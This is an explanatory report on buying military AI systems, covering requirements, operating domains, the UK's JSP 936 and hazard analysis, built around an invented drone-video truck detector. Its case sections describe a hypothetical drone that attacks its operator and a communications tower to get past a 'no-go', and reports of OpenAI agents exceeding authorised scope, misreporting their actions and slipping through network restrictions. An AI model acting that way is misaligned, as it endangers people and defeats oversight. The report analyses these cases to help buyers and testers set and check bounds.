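# Finding How Procured Military AI Systems May Fail, and Telling Their Operators

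## How armed forces buy AI systems, and who decides

Military procurement is how armed forces and defence ministries acquire the equipment, software and services they need for operations. They acquire much of the artificial intelligence (AI) they use this way. Commercial companies develop it, and a military team buys it as a standalone product, an upgrade to equipment already in service, or part of a larger system. The buyer must then find out where the system will miss its objective or overstep a limit, and explain this to the people who will use it, most of whom had no part in the purchase.

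In an invented example, an army brigade flies small drones over roads and has too few analysts to watch the video. It wants software that marks every military truck in the picture. A company offers a tool that marked 95 of every 100 military trucks in the company's own test footage and wrongly marked 2 of every 100 other vehicles. All of that footage was shot in summer, but the brigade expects to use the tool in winter.

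### From a need to a tool in service

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), divides a typical purchase into six phases: assessment of operational requirements; specification of technical requirements; exploration of suppliers and solicitation of tenders; evaluation, negotiation and selection; contract and delivery management; and review.

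While the brigade is assessing its requirements, it has no tool to test, but its analysts already know that they miss trucks under trees, under camouflage nets, or parked among farm lorries. Every decision is still open, including whether to buy AI at all. Goussac and Boulanin want the buyer to ask at this stage whether an approach without AI could do the job, which for the brigade might mean more analysts.

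During specification, the buyer turns the need into requirements it can test and enforce. Writing them exposes gaps, such as whether a civilian lorry full of ammunition counts as a military truck, or whether the tool must work over snow. Changing an answer at this stage takes an afternoon. If the brigade forgets to ask one of these questions, its testers and lawyers will have no requirement to test against or enforce.

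When the buyer goes to the market, it mostly learns what suppliers claim. It can ask where the figure of 95 in 100 comes from, and if it learns that the footage is all from summer, it can still rewrite the tender or look elsewhere. During evaluation, it can also run the competing tools on its own video. The brigade does this, but its video is all from autumn, so it still doesn't know how the tools perform in snow when it chooses one.

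The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. In the invented case, the first snow falls after the contract is signed but before the tool is accepted. The testers film in the snow, and the tool marks only 60 of every 100 military trucks in their video. The brigade can demand retraining on winter video if the contract provides for it, or refuse delivery if the contract requires the tool to work in snow. Otherwise it can accept the tool with a restriction or, as it does here, with a warning.

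Reviewing the tool once it is in service can produce the most revealing evidence, because operators are using it on the real roads in the real weather. At that stage the brigade can change its instructions, restrict the tool or withdraw it, but only the supplier can change the tool itself.

Goussac and Boulanin point out that these phases often overlap and repeat for AI. Suppliers retrain their models as new data arrive, so the brigade may be testing a spring version while its operators still use the winter one. A failure that testers measured in the old version may have disappeared from the new one or become worse.

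### Why nobody could read the failure off the code

A programmer building a conventional truck detector would write rules that mark a vehicle as a truck if it is over a certain length and has three axles and a canvas cover. A reviewer who reads those rules can see that the detector will miss a truck without its cover.

Nearly all current recognition software instead uses machine learning. The developers collect many thousands of images in which people have outlined the trucks. A training program runs the images through a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It repeatedly compares the resulting marks with the human outlines and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The supplier delivers the formula with its final weights. Everything specific to trucks is in the weights, though no single weight represents a feature such as a canvas cover, and the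 same code would mark cats if it were given different weights.

The developers therefore cannot easily tell which features of an image the marks depend on. In the invented tool, they might depend on dust. Trucks raise dust on dry summer roads, so nearly every truck in the training footage came with a plume, but trucks on snow raise none. Nobody chose dust as a criterion, and nobody would find it by reading the code. The UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, warns that AI can respond to different features of the data than a person would. It also describes how machine learning disrupts ordinary engineering checks. Engineers normally trace each requirement on a system through more detailed requirements to the code that fulfils it, and back again. With machine learning, the trace often breaks at the most detailed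 level because no one wrote the steps that lead from "mark trucks" to a mark.

Goussac and Boulanin put the contrast in terms of determinism: an aircraft or a missile, given the same inputs and conditions, behaves in a predictable way that testers can measure and repeat. This is not quite where the difficulty lies. A recognition model whose weights no longer change will normally give the same marks for the same frame every time. What testers lack is a way to reason from that frame to the next one, in which the light has changed or the truck has turned. (Language models add a difficulty of their own, since suppliers usually run them with an element of chance, and the same question can draw different answers.)

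So the evidence has to come mainly from trials, which cover only some of the conditions a system will meet. The Ministry of Defence accepts this and tells its staff to judge a system by its measured performance and overall risk, even when no one can explain an individual output. They must not adopt AI if the remaining uncertainty is too great.

### Four kinds of product

The truck tool is a recognition model, which turns sensor data into labels. It can miss a truck or label something else as a truck, and testers can count both kinds of error if they have enough video.

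Decision aids use many kinds of information to propose something, such as a supply route, an allocation of drones to tasks or a plan of attack. Testers often have no agreed right answer to compare a proposal with, and errors can come from the data as easily as from the model. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), a commentary in War on the Rocks, describes a US strike in the Iran war that hit a school, allegedly on the basis of outdated data. An algorithm had reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it did not catch the error.

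Autonomous vehicles and weapons choose and carry out the steps towards a goal that people set. The ministry says their overall activity may be predictable even when individual actions are not. Ukraine uses drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own, because Russian jamming disrupts the links that remote control depends on. An operator who has lost the link cannot correct the drone, so she needs to know before launch how it may fail. In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

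General-purpose language models fit least well into a procurement system, because their suppliers did not build them for any one military task. The same model can draft a leave form or summarise intercepted messages. Connected to other software, it can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, such as searching databases and sending requests. Such a product has hardly any operating domain (the conditions its makers designed and tested it for) that the buyer could adopt. Its errors are also hard to notice, because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

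Whether JSP 936 applies to a language model depends on how the model is used. It covers language models in personnel applications but excludes common office tools where the resulting material carries little risk. A staff officer who pastes an intelligence report into the office assistant may therefore bring that use under JSP 936 without buying anything. Such cases are likely to become more common. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from the Ministry of Defence's leaders to all staff, sets the aim of making the most advanced models available at every security classification.

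A single weapon may combine several kinds of AI, such as pattern recognition, decision support and autonomous navigation, and the buyer may acquire them all as parts of a vehicle without running a separate competition for the AI.

### Those who find a failure and those who meet it

Several people and organizations are involved in buying, checking and using the truck tool. The buyer is the military team that specifies, selects, contracts for and accepts it. The supplier builds or provides it, and if the tool uses another company's model, that company is also a supplier. Testers may work for the buyer, the supplier or a third party. A legal reviewer considers whether the armed forces may lawfully use it. The risk owner, an official or a commander, formally accepts the remaining risk. The local commander decides when and where to use the tool, and the operator uses it at a screen.

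The testers know about the snow and put the figure of 60 in 100 into a report. The buyer shows it to the risk owner, who accepts the tool with a warning. The following winter, a new operator who arrived over the summer is watching several feeds at once. One shows a snow-covered road on which the tool has marked nothing. If the tool misses a truck, it gives no error message, and the display looks the same as it would if the road were empty.

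Such findings follow much the same path under British rules. JSP 936 requires project teams to communicate a system's operating context to both risk owners and operators. But when teams find a failure mode they cannot design out, or a weakness an adversary could exploit, they need only tell the risk owner. Where uncertainty is considerable, the risk owner must communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. Training should also cover the system's limitations. Even so, a specific result such as the one about snow reaches the operator only if someone further up passes it on.

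Projects whose ethical risk is rated critical need approval from the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases from ministers. The service or organisation concerned can approve those rated moderate or minor. Assessors rate the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If one safeguard is an operator checking the marks, the assessors are assuming that the operator knows when the marks need checking.

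Knowledge can also get lost when a system moves between organisations. Each British defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for its governance of AI. When a tool moves from the organisation that developed it to one that will use it, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. These officers do not test or certify systems themselves, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), so they depend on what the testers wrote down. The ministry expects such transfers to increase. Goussac and Boulanin ask states to be clear about how information flows from technical evaluators to decision-makers, but their request covers that flow only as far as the risk owner and the commander.

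In Ukraine, military units can buy directly through Brave1, a state-led programme with an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products, so the buyer and the operator may belong to the same unit. A unit that buys for itself will hear about failures quickly, but it is less likely to have its own testers.

The legal reviewer's task comes from treaty law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers could therefore disagree over whether the article covers the truck tool, which only marks vehicles, although an artillery officer may fire on the marks. They could also disagree over whether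 a retrained version is new. Either way, they need the testers' figures, because a tool that marks civilian lorries raises a different legal question from one that misses trucks.

### JSP 936 on paper and in practice

The Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. The public version dates from November 2024, but the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that officials had issued the directive internally by that May. It applies to all ministry staff, from researchers to end users, at every stage from the first idea to disposal, and distinguishes what they "must" do from what they "should" do. If a project cannot comply, staff may adapt the requirements, provided they assess and manage the added risk. Ministry teams must also require suppliers, through their contracts, to demonstrate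 that they are competent to deliver.

Officials write in the cover note that JSP 936 is in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. They add that organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Outsiders cannot easily follow that progress. The second part of the publication, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page for a discussion tool that the ministry's research laboratory helped to make.

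The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version is due by November 2026. No revision was known as of late October 2026. In a June 2026 letter, the ministry's leaders promised to develop its legal and ethical framework for AI, but they did not mention JSP 936, whose future role is unclear. A taskforce they set up to speed delivery has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

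Public evidence on implementation comes largely from the Ministry of Defence. For *Laying the Groundwork*, the ministry drew on statements from its responsible-AI officers, who cover 17 organisations, and concluded that implementation is "at a formative stage". Every statement said the most significant challenge was the supply of suitably qualified and experienced staff. That shortage matters in cases like the snow, because someone has to think of filming trucks in winter and then do it. Organisations also reported that they urgently need more consistent contract terms, and some lack the maturity to act as intelligent customers, who can tell a sound product from a poor one.

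The ministry says that its governance matches its level of AI activity, but this is its own assessment, and it does not say how many systems its organisations assessed, restricted or refused. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The commentary in War on the Rocks calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about implementation. JSP 936 already requires testing, so the call for transparency matters more. Without published results, nobody outside the ministry can establish how often testing takes place or what it finds.

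## Objectives, limits and the ways a system can depart from them

Before a buyer can look for failures, it must decide what the system should do and what the system must not do. The brigade in the invented example has learned that its truck tool marks only 60 of every 100 military trucks in snow. The commander will call that a failure, but the supplier may disagree because nobody asked for a tool that works in snow.

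### Four meanings of "objective"

An objective is what a system should achieve, stated so that one can tell whether it did. But a commander, a contract officer, a tester and a software engineer discussing the same system often mean different things by its objective. The commander means her intent, the result she wants from the operation. The contract officer means the written requirement that the supplier must satisfy. The tester means a measure, such as the share of trucks found in a set of test videos. The engineer means the quantity that the training program raises or lowers as it adjusts the model's weights. Each of the last three is a substitute for the one before it and may not fully capture it.

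In the invented example, the commander wants to hear early enough to act when the enemy moves supplies towards the front, and does not want anyone to fire on farm lorries. The brigade turns this into a requirement that the tool find at least 90% of military trucks and wrongly mark at most 2% of civilian ones. The requirement applies by day, from 100 to 300 metres above the ground, over roads, villages and open farmland. The 90% is a figure for recall, the share of things of a given kind that a system finds, and the 2% is a false-mark rate, the share of other things that it wrongly marks.

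The requirement already omits part of the intent. The analysts had trouble with trucks under trees, but the requirement doesn't cover woods. It also doesn't account for the amount of civilian traffic. Suppose that 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 military ones use the roads in a day. A tool that exactly meets the requirement marks 9 of the military trucks and 20 of the civilian ones, so fewer than a third of its 29 marks are correct. The commander wanted a warning she could act on, but her staff would have to check all 29 marks to find the 9 military trucks. The brigade could have worked this out from an ordinary traffic count before it approached any supplier.

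The 90% figure also needs a justification. *Measuring Reliability*, a card in a discussion tool that the UK defence laboratory Dstl helped to make, advises teams to balance operational needs against the consequences of failure. It says that an AI system that replaces people should be at least as reliable as they are. To apply that minimum, the brigade would have to give its analysts the same video as its tool and count what they find. Even if their scores matched, the analysts and the tool would not be interchangeable, because two tired analysts tend to miss different trucks, while two copies of the tool will miss the same ones in the same video.

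Testers then have to turn the requirement into something they can count, which they can do in more than one way. Suppose a test video shows ten trucks. Eight drive slowly along an open road, each in view for 500 frames (the still pictures that make up a video), and the tool marks them in every frame. Two drive quickly between barns, each in view for 50 frames, and the tool never marks them. If testers count a truck once for every frame it appears in, the tool has found 4,000 out of 4,100, or nearly 98%. If they count each truck only once, it has found eight out of ten, which falls short of the requirement.

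The supplier's own figures raise a similar doubt. The supplier reported that the tool wrongly marked 2 of every 100 other vehicles, but these include cars, and the requirement concerns civilian trucks. If 80 of every 100 were cars that the tool never marked, and the other 20 were all civilian trucks, then the tool wrongly marked 10% of civilian trucks. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that every requirement state how testers will demonstrate that it has been met, with meaningful measures of acceptable performance. Adding "counted by vehicle, among civilian trucks only" to this requirement would have helped.

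Training replaces the measure with yet another quantity. A training program can make little direct use of a target of "at least 90%", because a pass-or-fail result does not show which of the millions of weights to change. Engineers therefore use a loss, a number that falls gradually as the model's marks come closer to the outlines people drew. Unless they decide otherwise, the loss may treat every vehicle alike. If only 2 of every 100 vehicles in the footage are military trucks, a model that never marks anything is right about 98 of them, and training can drift towards that answer. The ministry notes that, for reasons like this, developers may need to over-represent rare kinds of object in the data.

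Even then, the trained model usually produces a score for each vehicle, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool draws a mark. With a lower threshold, the tool finds more military trucks but also marks more civilian ones. The balance between 90% and 2%, which the brigade thought it had settled in the requirement, may depend on a threshold that an engineer at the supplier left at its default.

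Engineers of conventional software guard against such gaps by breaking requirements down. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence distinguishes high-level software requirements, which state what the software should do, from low-level ones, which state how it will do it. "Mark military trucks" is a high-level requirement, while a rule about axles would be a low-level one. Developers don't write such rules in machine learning, so they often can't trace the high-level requirements to the code, as the Ministry warns in paragraph 139.

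The ministry instead makes teams demonstrate that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The description of the footage therefore partly replaces the missing rules. A reviewer who cannot read the weights can still check how much of the training video shows winter roads. For the same reason, the high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. This is a weaker guarantee than a rule. A rule about axles determines what the software does with every three-axle vehicle, while ten hours of snow footage only make the tool more likely to find trucks in snow.

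Engineers who have only the data to guide them may also be tempted to tune the design for the highest possible scores on the training and test sets. The ministry warns that flaws in those sets then drive performance in the field. In the invented case, a supplier could raise its score of 95 in 100 on summer footage by letting the model rely even more on dust.

Two of these meanings have their own checks. Verification tests whether a system meets its requirements, and validation tests whether it meets the user's needs. The brigade verifies the tool by counting trucks in video. To validate the tool, it would have to give it to the analysts during an exercise and see whether the commander hears about the convoys in time. A tool that produces 20 false marks a day could pass the count but fail the exercise.

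### Where a system works, and what it may do

The figures in a requirement hold only within the operating domain, which is the set of conditions the system was designed and tested for. Official documents call this the operational design domain (ODD). For the invented tool, these conditions include light, height, ground and season. They also include the camera, radio link and screen, because the Ministry of Defence recommends that a digital system's domain cover the other systems it works with. For example, a model trained on sharp footage may do worse on video compressed for a weak radio link.

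A supplier and a buyer can have different domains in mind without noticing. The supplier built its tool on summer footage, and the brigade asked for roads by day without mentioning the season, so the brigade might argue that its requirement covers snow-covered roads. The approved domain, as JSP 936 calls it, is narrower than either side's reading because it includes only the environment in which someone has demonstrated acceptable performance. The testers filmed in snow, but the tool's recall there was 60%, well below the required 90%, so the approved domain excludes snow.

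A similar mismatch arises when armed forces buy a civilian robot or vehicle. The ministry requires project teams to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was designed for and those in which soldiers will use it. This difference is large for a delivery robot that works on pavements, among people who mostly leave it alone. The teams must then test how far performance drops.

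The domain describes where a system works, while a limit sets what it must not do, or a place, time or function it must stay within. The two can differ. The brigade accepted its tool with a warning and no restriction, so operators may use it over snow, where it works badly. They may not use it over a neighbouring country's roads, even though it might work well there.

Limits can be geographic, temporal, functional or legal. The brigade might confine the tool to its own sector and to the hours between sunrise and sunset. It might allow the tool to draw marks on a screen but forbid it to send coordinates to the artillery. Each of these limits is easy to check, and the brigade could enforce the first two with a simple program that cuts the video feed outside that sector or those hours.

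Legal limits take more work, because the law mostly places duties on people. Soldiers must not direct attacks at civilians, but no tester can measure a truck detector against that rule. The buyer has to derive a narrower limit from it, for instance that no mark may reach the artillery before an officer has looked at the picture. Teams may also have to consider the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how the military may use force. JSP 936 requires teams to tell the relevant stakeholders about any controls that keep a system's use lawful.

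No binding treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but left open whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If they did, predictability would itself become a legal limit, and a buyer that could not foresee how a weapon would behave might have no lawful way to use it.

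People describe an operating domain in words such as "daylight" and "summer", but the model responds to features of the picture that nobody listed. Suppose again that the invented tool depends on dust. A wet day in July meets every condition in the written domain, but no truck raises a plume, and the tool misses most of the trucks. The supplier may then say that "dry roads" had been part of the domain all along. If the supplier can redraw the domain after each failure, no failure will ever count as an error within it. The brigade should therefore fix the domain in the contract before the trials. Because an operator cannot see which features the tool's marks depend on, the contract should use conditions she can check for herself, such as whether a road is wet.

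### Six kinds of departure

A system can miss a truck for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The supplier can retrain a model, the commander can avoid using a tool in snow, and the buyer can rewrite a test, but none of them can do the others' part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2022 that engineers, programme managers and operators in the US military need shared terms that each cover one concept. The table divides departures from an objective or a limit into six kinds and illustrates each with an instance from the invented example.

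| Departure | Question that identifies it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Error inside the operating domain | Did the system go wrong in approved conditions, in a way that the test counts as an error? | On a clear summer day, the tool misses one truck in a column of twelve. |
| Failure outside the operating domain | Were these conditions in which nobody had shown that the system works? | The tool misses 40 of every 100 trucks in snow. |
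| Measure met, intent missed | In approved conditions, could the system do this every time and still pass its test? | The tool finds 90 of 100 trucks, and the 10 it misses are all the fuel tankers. |
| Action beyond authorised scope | Did the system do something that nobody had permitted, whether or not it turned out well? | An upgraded version sends a truck's coordinates straight to the artillery. |
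| Failure induced by an adversary | Did someone bring it about on purpose? | Enemy drivers cover their trucks with farm tarpaulins. |
| Failure in the exchange between person and machine | Did someone act on a wrong belief about what the system had done or could do? | An operator takes an unmarked snowy road for an empty one. |

The requirement allows for some errors inside the operating domain. Missing one truck in ten is within the contract, and the Ministry of Defence accepts that some systems can tolerate wrong individual outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. An operator who knows the error rate can plan for it, perhaps by sending a second drone along an important road from another angle, but she cannot rely on that rate outside the domain. CSET distinguishes accuracy, which is how close results are to the truth, from robustness, which is a system's ability to keep up its performance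 as circumstances vary. A tool may be accurate in every test and still lack robustness if all the tests were alike.

The ministry also requires teams to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain. It mentions two options, failing safe, which means going into a harmless state, usually by stopping, and failing operational, which means carrying on well enough to finish the job. Stopping may be safe for a vehicle, but it is safe for the truck tool only if a notice appears on the screen, since a stopped tool would otherwise look the same as an empty road.

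When a system scores well on a measure but doesn't do what its buyer intended, more testing with the same measure will not help. A US Air Force exercise called DASH-2 shows how this could happen with planning tools. According to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which summarises a report by Breaking Defense, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times the rate. Some of the ten would not have worked. A buyer who scored the tools on plans per minute would have missed this, and a staff officer would have had to spend some of the time saved identifying the plans to discard. Counting only workable plans would bring the measure closer to the intent, but someone would have to define "workable", which is much harder for a plan than for a truck.

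A good result does not excuse an action beyond a system's authorised scope. If the upgraded truck tool sends accurate coordinates to the artillery, it has still done something the brigade reserved for an officer. A plain recognition model can hardly exceed its limits this way, because it can only draw marks. Connecting it to a radio or a firing system makes this possible, and the risk is especially high for language-model agents because they need access to other software to be useful.

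Adversaries can interfere with a system while it is running, by giving it misleading inputs, or beforehand, by planting corrupted examples in the training data. Unlike the other failures, these are ones an enemy can repeat. Snow falls whatever the tool's weaknesses, so a failure rate measured in snow stays useful until the tool changes. But an enemy who discovers that tarpaulins work will put one on every truck, and the failure rate measured for tarpaulins will then apply to the whole convoy. The enemy can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Drivers who notice that brigades with this tool rarely spot them on wet roads will wait for rain. The Ministry of Defence says that risk analyses should cover the reasonably predictable behaviour of others, hostile or not, including what happens when that behaviour takes the system outside its domain.

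The exchange between person and machine can fail even when the system performs exactly as tested. In the invented example, the brigade has told its operators to check every mark before passing it on. This catches civilian lorries that the tool has wrongly marked, but it never catches a military truck that the tool has missed, because there is no mark to check. Nobody has the job of watching the unmarked road. The operator may believe the tool is watching it, and the buyer may believe the operator is. JSP 936 requires an analysis of which functions fall to people and which to AI, across all modes of use, and such an analysis should expose the gap. The directive also recommends that teams identify what other sources of information an operator has when AI advises her, since she will lean harder on the tool if she has no others. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without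 enough checking, makes this worse.)

One event can fit several rows of the table. On the snowy road, the tool fails outside its domain, and the operator acts on a wrong belief about what it can do. Both descriptions are needed because retraining the tool would address the failure, while telling the operator about snow would correct the belief.

### Three hard cases

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above, and had it search for several missiles. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent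 of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

This was a failure outside the operating domain, so far as an experimental program has one. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles had all changed, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. No adversary was involved, although Defense One took the result as a reminder that enemies might fool such systems with false data. Simpson said the algorithm was not at fault and the Air Force had fed it the wrong training data. That is a fair diagnosis, but a buyer could equally say the testers had used it with the wrong sensor. The remedy would have been either to widen the domain with more training data from above or to stay within it by using only the oblique sensor.

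A recogniser computes its confidence from the same picture and weights as its answer, so an unfamiliar picture can make both wrong. A figure of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten of the answers given at that level are correct, and only a test under the conditions of use can establish that. If an operator had seen "90%" beside each missile and believed it, the failure of recognition would have led to a failure in the exchange. The case is good evidence that both failures can happen at once, but poor evidence of how often they do. Simpson gave round figures for one experiment and the article does not specify what counted as right, so nobody should use them to estimate the accuracy of a product on sale in 2026.

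The second case is hypothetical. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final instruction. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, training in the story had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, so the drone attacked the operator when given a "no-go". After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using. Many people thought Hamilton was describing a real simulation. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), the Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment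 from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible.

A thought experiment can test whether the six questions give sensible answers, though it provides no evidence about how likely such behaviour is. In the story, training rewarded the number of sites destroyed, but the commander wanted sites destroyed only when a person agreed. The drone could attack its operator every time and still get a perfect score, so it satisfied the measure without doing what the commander intended. It also exceeded its authorised scope. The first problem suggests changing what training rewards, but when engineers do this in the story, the drone attacks the tower instead. The second suggests changing what the drone is able to do. The plot works only if the drone can fire without a "go", so that silencing the operator removes an obstacle. If the weapon stays locked until it receives a coded signal,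 a drone that destroys the tower can no longer destroy anything else.

Evidence of a related problem came from a commercial developer, OpenAI, in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help, in October, but shelved it after internal tests. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI called the inaccurate disclosure deceptive behaviour and found more of it than in the previous model.

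Going beyond a task without checking back is a failure of scope. The inaccurate reports are a failure in the exchange between person and machine. A buyer can classify them this way without deciding whether the model intends to deceive, since the user ends up with a wrong belief about what the system did in either case. The two failures are worse together, because a person who supervises an agent through its own reports may never learn that it left its scope. A buyer would want a separate record of the agent's actions, kept by software that the agent cannot alter.

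Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, but that OpenAI finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. A buyer who compared the two models only on completed tasks might well have preferred the one that OpenAI withheld. The public accounts come from the company and give no rates for these behaviours, so they show that the problem was serious enough to stop a release but reveal little about how often a military user would encounter it.

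### Listing errors or setting bounds

The repairs in Hamilton's story suggest an objection to writing requirements at all, which is that nobody can list everything a system should not do. The engineers forbid an attack on the operator but forget the tower, and if they forbid an attack on the tower, they may forget the generator that powers it. JSP 936 itself lists imprecise requirements and unpredictable specific behaviour among the differences between AI and traditional software. On this view, a requirement such as 90% and 2% gives false comfort, because the failure that matters will be one nobody thought to write down.

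A buyer can limit a system's behaviour without listing possible errors, by naming the few actions it permits and ruling out the rest. The brigade can give the truck tool access to the video and the ability to draw on a screen, with no connection to anything else. The tool then cannot send coordinates to the artillery, delete its own records or contact another unit, and the brigade does not need to have imagined any of these actions to prevent them. The brigade still needs foresight, but mostly about its own work, because it has to know what the analysts need from the tool. It can learn this by asking them.

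Bounds also make errors easier to notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* cites Luke Cropsey, who led a US Air Force effort to join some 50 programmes into a single battle network. He argues that in narrow uses people still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like, so they can second-guess the system. This is convincing when a system marks a truck in an image, because the operator can check the mark against the image. It is less convincing for a plan of attack involving dozens of aircraft, which is valuable because no one could have worked it out in the time available.

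How well a bound holds depends on what enforces it. A lock on a weapon or a missing network connection works whatever the model computes, but an instruction to a language model is only an input, which the model may not follow. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that UK government testers tried the shelved model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards. It sometimes went beyond its scope, even when its instructions excluded everything not listed. Technical barriers can also have gaps, and Digital Trends describes another OpenAI agent that got out through one in the company's network restrictions. The buyer therefore has to test the bounds as well as the system inside them, although testing a few barriers is easier than testing for everything the system might do wrong.

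Tight bounds can make a system less useful. An agent that must ask permission at every obstacle saves its user little time, and a drone that needs a coded signal before it fires cannot fire once jamming has cut the link. The commander may then have to replace the signal with bounds that don't depend on the link, such as a small area and a short time in which the drone may attack. She must then be confident that no civilians will enter that area during that time.

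The reply answers the objection well for actions beyond authorised scope but much less well for the other departures. When the truck tool leaves a truck unmarked on a snowy road, it stays within every bound the brigade could reasonably set. It marks trucks only on the screen, only by day and only over the brigade's own sector. To find that failure, someone still has to think of snow, either by working through the conditions before the trials or by going out to film in them.

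## Predicting failures before testing begins

Someone has to think of a condition, such as snow, before anyone can test for it. Hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, made before the harm occurs. A team can carry one out from a design, a supplier's description or a demonstration, while it can still change a requirement in an afternoon. In the invented example, the brigade learned how badly its tool works in snow only after signing the contract. Suppose it had spent a week looking for ways the tool could fail before writing the tender, with the supplier's description, some of the summer footage and two analysts who know the roads.

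### Part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it might fail, what could cause the failure, and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. She usually rates each failure by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it would be, and deals with the worst ones first.

The truck tool depends on a camera, a radio link, the model, the threshold for drawing a mark, and a screen. A fogged lens blurs the picture, which the operator will see. A weak link may drop frames, so a fast truck crosses the gap between two barns unseen. For the model, the analyst can write "leaves a military truck unmarked", but she will struggle to name a cause, because the model has no separate part for recognizing axles or canvas covers that could fail on its own.

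Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, use a checklist of causes instead. Their paper is about how the US Navy certifies weapons as safe. They list 31 possible root causes, including mislabelled training data, a lack of rare examples and operators relying too heavily on the system. They pair each cause with each of at least 15 functions of a weapon, from storage to target recognition, which gives at least 465 combinations to assess. In one example, a weapon uses radar to recognise a turning point on its route. Someone has labelled the ground there as 1,500 feet high instead of 1,500 metres, so the weapon is likely to fly into it.

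An analyst with a checklist this long is unlikely to overlook a whole kind of cause. But "a lack of rare examples" could apply to almost any recogniser, so she still has to work out which examples her tool lacked.

FMEA also works poorly for harm that no broken part causes. Slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, describe a spacecraft with sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, which the software requirements did not cover. Engineers had also started the software early to spread the load on the processor. The software mistook the signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Snow could make the truck tool fail in the same way, even with the camera, link, model and screen all working as designed.

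### Unsafe commands and wrong beliefs

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from a harm and works back to its possible causes. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes its four stages.

In the first stage, the team lists losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept, and hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. It then rewrites each hazard as a constraint that forbids it. For the brigade, one loss is its artillery killing civilians. The hazard is a farm lorry on the target list, and the constraint is that the list must not include farm lorries.

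The second stage is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Arrows in one direction stand for commands and arrows in the other for feedback. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program.

In the third stage, the team takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- someone gives it when it does harm;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
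- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

STPA counts any directive as a command, so the brigade can include the operator's report that a convoy is on the road, because the report triggers the commander's response. The operator might miss a convoy that is there, report farm lorries as a convoy, send the report after the trucks have passed, or fail to withdraw it after they have turned off.

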